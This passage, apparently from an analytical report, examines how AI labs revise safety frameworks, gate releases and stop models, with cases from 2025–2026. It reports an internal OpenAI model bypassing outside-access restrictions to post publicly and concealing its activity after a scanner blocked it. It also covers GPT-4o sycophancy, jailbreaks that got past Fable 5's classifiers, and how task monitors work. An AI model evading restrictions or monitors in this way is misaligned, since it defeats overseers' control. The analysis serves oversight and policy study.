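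This doesn't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall. Labs also added 173 commitments, and the added and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the 230 that labs weakened, removed or relocated. But this comparison counts every commitment equally, even though a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for the loss of a promise to halt.

Some revisions removed numbers that a fixed limit depends on. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It changed the comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. xAI had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, and replaced this with a general judgement about whether risks were acceptable. An outsider could have checked the old limits against a test result, but would struggle to check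 the new ones.

Labs also sometimes replaced a file without changing its version number. Meta did this with version 1.1 in March 2025, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models, made by one of the labs under study, assisted with the first pass and then repeated it three times. They also independently re-coded the 249 entries on which any of the repeats had disagreed with Zhu's codes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less about whether the lab had announced a change. Their agreement on that question was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

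The strict figure fell only slightly during these checks, from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient one fell from 53 to 30, so it depends much more on who does the coding. Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict figure to 49 per cent and the lenient one to 20. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether frontier labs are unusually quiet about their revisions.

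### Vaguer about weaker commitments

Under the strict standard, labs were silent about 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Silence was more common for weakening changes in seven of the eight revisions that had an account. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, in 2024. If labs were equally likely to be silent about both kinds of change, at least seven of the eight revisions would show this pattern by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time.

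However, the difference almost disappears under the lenient standard, where the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Labs were about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to name only the general subject without saying what had changed.

Structural secrecy, Vaughan's explanation for why NASA's top managers missed the O-ring problem, can account for incomplete changelogs, since the people who write them know which changes they meant to make and may overlook the rest. But it doesn't explain why weakenings would be harder to find than strengthenings. Zhu thinks decoupling fits this pattern better. In the sociology of organisations, decoupling means that an organisation shows one structure to outsiders while its members practise another. Such an organisation would describe its new safeguards in detail and say less about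 the ones it had loosened.

The fit is imperfect, because Zhu compared frameworks with labs' descriptions of them, and neither shows what the labs do in practice. The full text of each new version was also usually public, so a patient reader could have found the changes. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to hide anything, and suggests that the frameworks' writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new measures. However, they didn't mention 62 per cent of additions, a higher share than for strengthenings, whereas enthusiasm for new measures would lead one to expect additions to be announced most often.

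The result still weakens the case that drift is wholly innocent. At NASA, better information might have changed the minds of people who believed the O-rings were safe. But if people at a lab know that a commitment has become weaker and describe it vaguely, more information won't help. Someone outside the lab would have to compare the texts. The evidence is modest, though, because it rests on 54 strengthenings and a distinction on which the coders often disagreed.

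The best remedy for vague changelogs is a redline, a copy of the framework with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu checked the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries failed to specify two of them. But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0 itself, its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. Its explanation of about 14,000 words didn't specify 58 of them, including the end of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of the 86 changes.

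### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic announced the best-known change in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training, delay release or both whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", a change that Zhu coded as a silent weakening.

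Version 2.2, from May 2025, still contained firm promises. Anthropic would pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed stricter security and that security was not yet in place. One clause read, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." That was much closer to a shutdown capability than a promise to delay a release was, because deleting every copy of the weights would also have ended internal use.

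Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed both promises. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that "highly capable" is a very high bar, roughly a model that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

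Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if others didn't match them. Anthropic now starts from its existing safeguards and adds stricter ones if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Continuing would once have required Anthropic to invoke an exception, but it is now the default, and someone must make the case for stopping, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch.

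Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

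Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a franker personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought competitors would treat such a pause as an opportunity and governments would probably find it alarmist.

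The old policy also gave everyone who prepared Anthropic's assessments a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would force the company to pause. This is a serious argument for removing the pause, since a pause requirement is useless if it biases the assessment that triggers it. But Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although Williams and Freund report that the company argues no well-established organisations exist for wide external review.

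The timing makes this change hard to interpret. According to the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic may have learned that the lower threshold was too vague to use, or it may have moved a limit that it was about to reach, or both.

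Chris Painter, METR's policy director, liked the new emphasis on publishing risks but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. The worry is that danger may rise gradually under a flexible policy without reaching a point where the lab has to stop, as in the calculation with ten per cent steps. A fixed limit may not prevent this either if it is vague enough that the lab can always argue it is just below the limit.

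Letting labs take competitors into account makes the problem worse. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and the third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider risk relative to competitors when making decisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules could let standards weaken collectively. If each lab may match its least careful rival, a small relaxation by one lab lowers the standard from which the others can relax further.

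### When a revision is learning

Labs have good reasons to revise a new kind of policy. Karnofsky expected the first version to be a rough draft and argues that rigid commitments can push a lab into expensive work that does little for safety. The policy required strong protection against people tricking the model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and Karnofsky credits it with getting teams across the company to work together on this, because the requirement was clear and achievable. The promises about later models weren't achievable, so they mainly encouraged people to argue about whether the promises applied.

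Version 3.0 replaced those promises with a public roadmap of safety goals and with Risk Reports, published every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that could add significant risk. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met at least one early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive, mainly because of the new reports and goals. They still worry that Anthropic is largely assessing its own work.

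An earlier case shows how hard it can be to tell learning from drift. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but a lab that had become used to missing deadlines could have made the same change and given the same reason.

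Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether labs revise their frameworks after new findings or after moves by competitors. Version 3.0 seems to be partly a result of learning and partly a response to competitive pressure. Anthropic cited findings about its tests and about what security was possible, but it also cited competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

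A lab's written policy is also a poor guide to what it does. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause under the old policy. Yet in November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was prepared to extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. Version 3.1 had already clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

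The November pause is good evidence that a lab can hold back a model without a written duty to do so, but weaker evidence about what the lab will do next time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Until that happens, a pause depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company and on how much a delay would cost at the time.

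### A gate that its owner can rewrite

One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Another comment made the most basic objection to such commitments, that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that the policies were always meant to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that early proposals openly included escape clauses. His reply addresses the charge of inconsistency better than the basic objection, because even a sincere promise gives little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

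This is a form of common-cause failure, because the commercial pressure to release a model also gives the lab a reason to loosen the condition blocking its release. If the executives who decide on release can also rewrite the condition, it is no more independent than a shutdown switch that they alone control. But a lab can give someone else the right to use a switch, and it could do the same with the right to rewrite a release condition.

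So far, the law does little to stop labs from rewriting their commitments. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, according to Stelling and colleagues. But if it changes the framework first, it only has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, Zhu explains. The European Union's Code of Practice requires more of signatories, including a changelog and a copy for the EU's AI Office within five business days. One commenter pointed out that signatories must also determine that the risks are acceptable before proceeding, but METR's extracts from the Code show that they define their own risk levels.

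Zhu proposes that labs should have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make loosening a commitment more embarrassing, which can matter. Karnofsky recalls that colleagues discussing a change to a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain it in their next public report. But embarrassment is a weaker barrier than a veto, and it depends on readers noticing the change.

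Anthropic has something closer to a veto for one kind of decision. If it goes ahead partly because its competitors are taking similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, must both approve the Risk Report. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request an outside review of these reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. A lab could extend this approach by requiring such a body's consent to weaken any condition for release, and by applying the weaker condition only to models whose training starts afterwards. The lab could still correct a bad rule, but not just to release a model that had failed the old one.

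## Staged release and restricted access in practice

A lab's past releases are better evidence of whether stepwise decisions work than its framework, which shows what it has promised. The oldest example, OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, revealed very little misuse, perhaps because the delay discouraged it or because few people wanted to misuse GPT-2.

OpenAI has since made gradual release its general approach, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that this gives society time to adjust to each new ability and lets the lab learn things from limited use that no test would have revealed. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also says that limited release needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI therefore treats the ability to stop as a necessary part of iterative deployment.

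The blog post *Staged release* argues that staging is unnecessary for a lab that tests its models well, leaves a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, and watches for misuse. The post adds that no lab seems to do all of this very well, and that staging will matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. By 2026, Anthropic thought its strongest models already presented significant risks.

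### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched the same model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards on several dangerous subjects. Only vetted organisations that defend computer systems could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic split the release because the model was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the core of Windows.

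Anthropic widened access in steps. In April it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. In early June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had said everyone else would have to wait until its safeguards were strong enough, and two months after the first release it decided they were.

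At least one step in the launch was due to limited computing capacity rather than safety. Anthropic planned to give subscribers Fable 5 for two weeks, then charge them extra for it until the company had enough capacity. An outsider who only counted the stages would have mistaken this step for a safety measure.

Anthropic restricts Fable 5 mainly at the level of single requests. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests and pass most of those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same with attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. Users see a notice when this happens. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests.

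Passing a request to a weaker model is a sensible response when most alarms are false. Suppose a million people use Fable 5 in a day, 20 of them are planning serious harm, and the classifiers trigger for 4 per cent of users. The classifiers will flag 40,000 people, of whom at least 39,980 are innocent. Anthropic couldn't reasonably ban them all or have staff investigate each one, but it can give them a slightly worse answer.

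Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to try to defeat the classifiers. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak (a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker first. To help with this, it announced that it would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The access restrictions on Fable 5 therefore rely on Anthropic being able to act against people who are already using it.

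Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier while a government order kept both models offline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the technique had not given access to any unusual capability. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says that government researchers who tested the safeguards also thought them extraordinarily strong.

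Anthropic attributes the limited damage to what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so a technique that gets only slightly past them still doesn't reach anything very dangerous. But this margin routinely inconveniences customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it censored basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

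Anthropic has promised to reduce these false alarms, and each reduction may well be reasonable. However, customers notice the harmless requests that the classifiers block but not the attacks, so nearly all the pressure is to shrink the margin, which is how drift would start. Anthropic could guard against this by repeating the original attacks, as well as the latest ones, after every adjustment.

### Who gets the unlocked versions

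Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. In June the company had no clear timeline for offering Mythos to more security teams, but these teams can now apply through a verification programme. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The table lists the tiers of both programmes in late 2026, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

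| Tier | Who can join | What the lab unlocks | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 users |
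| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra | Individuals need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

The top access tiers allow much more than standard access does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, or 2 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, for Red customers, completed 95 per cent. Its predecessor had completed 57 per cent, and security researchers had complained about the refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that a model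 with reduced safeguards carries extra risks, from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse, but considers them worth taking to help defenders.

Anthropic's vetting for Red Team Access relies partly on documents and partly on trusting applicants' statements. An in-house team needs evidence such as a security certificate or a redacted test report, and must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. Applicants also attest that they run background checks and control which devices their staff use. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

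Both companies can withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the terms that Daybreak customers accept let OpenAI suspend them without a refund. Some cut-offs are automatic. If an organisation on Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The same mechanism would work equally well if the trigger were a more dangerous event.

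OpenAI has already had to revoke access to Daybreak Blue for individual accounts affected by a technical fault in its identity checks, and it asked their owners to apply again, according to its troubleshooting guide.

As a replacement for a shutdown capability, vetted access is strongest on authority, because the contracts let the lab act without the customer's agreement. The lab can also revoke access quickly once someone decides to. Vetted access is weaker on independence, because the company that admitted a customer usually also judges whether that customer has misbehaved. It covers only the people the lab knows about, and according to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted model days after its launch. Revoking access also doesn't undo earlier use, since the customer keeps every exploit the model has already written.

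The lab must also be able to detect misuse. In June Anthropic said it would require all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days. It now lets some vetted customers with an existing exemption store nothing until it finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers. If someone at one of those customers misused the model, Anthropic would have no stored requests to search. The exemption may be justified for a bank with strict privacy rules, but exemptions of this kind can spread.

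Nobody knows how many attacks these gates have prevented. A criminal who fails an identity check leaves at most a rejected application, and one who gets the weaker model's answer may give up. Failures make the news, so any list of public cases will make gates look worse than they are. Comparing what a hired attacker can do with and without the safeguards is a better measure than counting blocked requests, most of which are harmless. By that measure, the gates keep a lot of help away from attackers.

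### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

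The update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and the model's personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

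Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, noticed anything wrong. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The checks were less independent than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings. OpenAI was therefore testing whether users approved of a model it had trained partly to win their approval. This is a common-cause failure, and a larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

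OpenAI had also tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents had a similar weakness, since they often failed to test the finished program.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The unmodified update was fully available for about two days, and the rollback was complete about four days after the rollout finished.

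This reversal met more of the five requirements than any gate did. It reached everyone using the update in ChatGPT, because OpenAI ran the copies, and it was fairly quick for a harm of this kind. OpenAI could order it without anyone else's consent. The decision was only partly independent, because OpenAI was reviewing its own earlier decision, though with complaints and usage data that the original reviewers had lacked. The reversal could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

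The rollback was also much easier than a shutdown would have been. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, so nobody lost access to ChatGPT. If the earlier version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving a harmful model running and taking a very popular product offline.

Sycophancy was also easy to notice, because millions of people could see that ChatGPT was praising them too much. A model that gave slightly too much help with a pathogen might cause no public complaint. OpenAI's main reform addresses the earlier failure, which was the decision to launch. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease might have been enough to stop the release.

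### Grok's image editing in January 2026

X, Elon Musk's social network, lets people ask the chatbot Grok to alter photographs. Around the start of 2026, many users asked it to undress women and, in some cases, children. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The same day, X posted a warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. When NPR (2026) later asked X about the images, a spokesperson pointed to that warning.

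The feature kept running after the warning. The researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok users on X generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period (The Washington Times, 2026). If that rate had held for the six days between the warning and the first restriction, users would have made nearly a million such images.

On 9 January, xAI, which makes Grok, limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. X holds subscribers' names and card details, so they may have been more careful. The number of explicit images fell noticeably. But TechSpot pointed out that anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app, and paying users could carry on as before. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quoted critics who called the change insulting and ineffective.

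Governments then went further than the company had. Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day, saying the block would last until effective safeguards were in place. On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X.

On 14 January X announced a broader restriction. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and X would block users from generating such images where they are illegal, DW reported. The next day, several reports suggested that the editing restriction was not yet working. On 16 January the Philippines also blocked Grok.

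Nearly three weeks later, nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them when the journalists asked, even after they told it that the people shown did not consent or would feel humiliated.

These corrections were slow and incomplete. Each closed one route but left another open, first for subscribers and then in the app and the chatbot. xAI ran Grok on its own service, so it could presumably have turned off image editing everywhere on 3 January and restored it once a safeguard had passed a test. The company seems to have had the technical means and the authority to do this, but not the willingness.

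The national blocks did not depend on the people who had released the feature. They covered the whole product, but only in the countries that imposed them. Neither the blocks nor X could undo what had already happened. X told India that it had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts, but people may have saved the pictures.

OpenAI reversed ChatGPT's flattery within days, while xAI had only partly corrected Grok's harmful image generation after a month. One possible reason is that the flattery annoyed ChatGPT's own users, whereas most of Grok's victims were not the customers making the images. A lab that waits for its customers to complain will be slow to notice harm to other people. A shutdown capability controlled by the lab would not have changed this unless someone accountable to the victims, such as a regulator, could also have triggered it.

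### Harm that starts inside the lab

Customers misused Grok, and better controls could have reduced that misuse by checking their identities or refusing their requests. But controls on customers could not have prevented the problems OpenAI had in the first half of 2026 with a model that only its own staff could use. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company's existing tests had not detected how persistently it would try to get around obstacles.

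In one case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's rules asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its entry there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, and Claude Opus 4.7, a competing lab's model, produced one of them. The leak did no obvious damage, but the method soon spread beyond OpenAI's control, as a more dangerous leak could have.

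In another case, the model tried to retrieve other participants' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way to hide what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was inadequate, because each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. A lab's release decisions can fail in the same way if it judges each one separately.

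OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of use.

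Staging helped here because OpenAI had applied it inside the company. Only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, so the problems appeared while there were few sessions to stop. This is good evidence for treating internal use as a release that needs its own gates. It is also evidence that such gates need a shutdown capability, since OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model from its own staff protected it after the tests had failed. The model responsible for the Hugging Face incident that summer was also not one that OpenAI was about to release.

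The new monitor can pause a session by itself, with a speed and authority that a weekly committee lacks. But it then alerts the user, who may resume the work after deciding that the alarm was false. That user usually wants the task finished. OpenAI has also been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. For the more serious alarms, requiring approval from a second person with no stake in the task would be safer.

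## Two stops in the summer of 2026

When OpenAI paused its long-running model earlier in 2026, it only had to cut off a limited group of its own staff. Two stops that summer were harder tests. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer, three days after their launch. In July OpenAI halted a set of internal tests, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw AI agents break the rules and six days after those agents finished breaking into another company.

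### Under five hours to switch off Fable 5

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials that the company's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei had argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

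The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, it later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

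Fable 5 kept responding to at least one customer for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Willison (2026), a software developer, could still use the model at 9:01 p.m. and then ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58, and the next attempt, at 9:59, produced an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

That was still quick for a product that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a harm had started when the order arrived and spread evenly over two days, a stop at 9:59 would have prevented about 90 per cent of it. But a loss like Knight Capital's, which took less than an hour, would have been over before the stop. Anthropic may have spent much of the evening deciding how to comply, so the delay doesn't show how fast its switch works.

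The stop was also less complete than a shutdown of every copy. Government researchers tested Fable 5's improved safeguards before the end of June, while the export controls were still in force, so somebody was presumably running the model for them. The cut-off was closer to withdrawing a product from the market than to the global "kill switch" S&P Global called it, because Anthropic kept the weights and could restart the service.

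### A switch without an agreed reason

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, but the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one. It considered the technique too narrow to justify a recall. Its main objection was that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic did support letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

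The government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Semafor, cited by Nolan, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. When a member of Congress later asked a Commerce official about Jassy's reported role in the affair, the official declined to confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global. Without seeing any such evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped an attack or overreacted to a routine search for bugs.

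The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreign nationals. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that answering a question over the internet exports the model, because the user never receives its weights or code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June with a similar argument. In a future emergency, a lab may hesitate to obey an order that it expects a court to overturn.

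However, a stop can be reasonable without proof. Sailors on an aircraft carrier may stop a landing on suspicion, and Challenger was lost partly because Thiokol's engineers were required to prove that launching was dangerous. Taking Fable 5 offline for a day while experts examined Amazon's report would have been defensible. Keeping it offline for more than two weeks without publishing the reason is harder to defend, because a long stop is far more disruptive than an aborted landing and there was time to explain it.

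The order was also badly matched to the danger. Officials feared that someone would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, but they divided users by nationality, which is a poor guide to what a person is asking the model to do. Anthropic already had classifiers that could pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. An order to send all such requests to that model until the company had fixed the fault would have addressed the danger more directly and left most customers unaffected. According to Sacks, officials had offered Anthropic the chance to fix the fault first, so the company may share the blame for the less targeted order.

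### Restoring access in stages

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other Mythos partners, in the US and abroad, would get the model back.

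Restarting the riskier version first makes some sense, because Anthropic had vetted its users and many of them defended critical infrastructure. The restart also shows how staged release can work alongside a shutdown switch. Once everything was off, the government and Anthropic could restore access one group at a time. Anthropic had to satisfy the government before each step, as Boeing had to satisfy regulators before the 737 MAX could fly again.

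Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban because Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. The use of a shutdown power also led to a new capability gate. Nolan reports that an administration official had told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

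The harm from the suspension is hard to measure. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before criminals could exploit them lost access for at least two weeks. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought the risk of another government shutdown could hurt the sale. French politicians argued that a country relying on foreign AI could lose access to it overnight.

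The order could harm safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make labs less open with the government about their models. If reporting a minor fault can take a company's main product offline worldwide, its employees have a reason to keep minor faults quiet. Near misses are useful only if someone reports them, so a government that wants to hear about faults early needs responses milder than a total ban.

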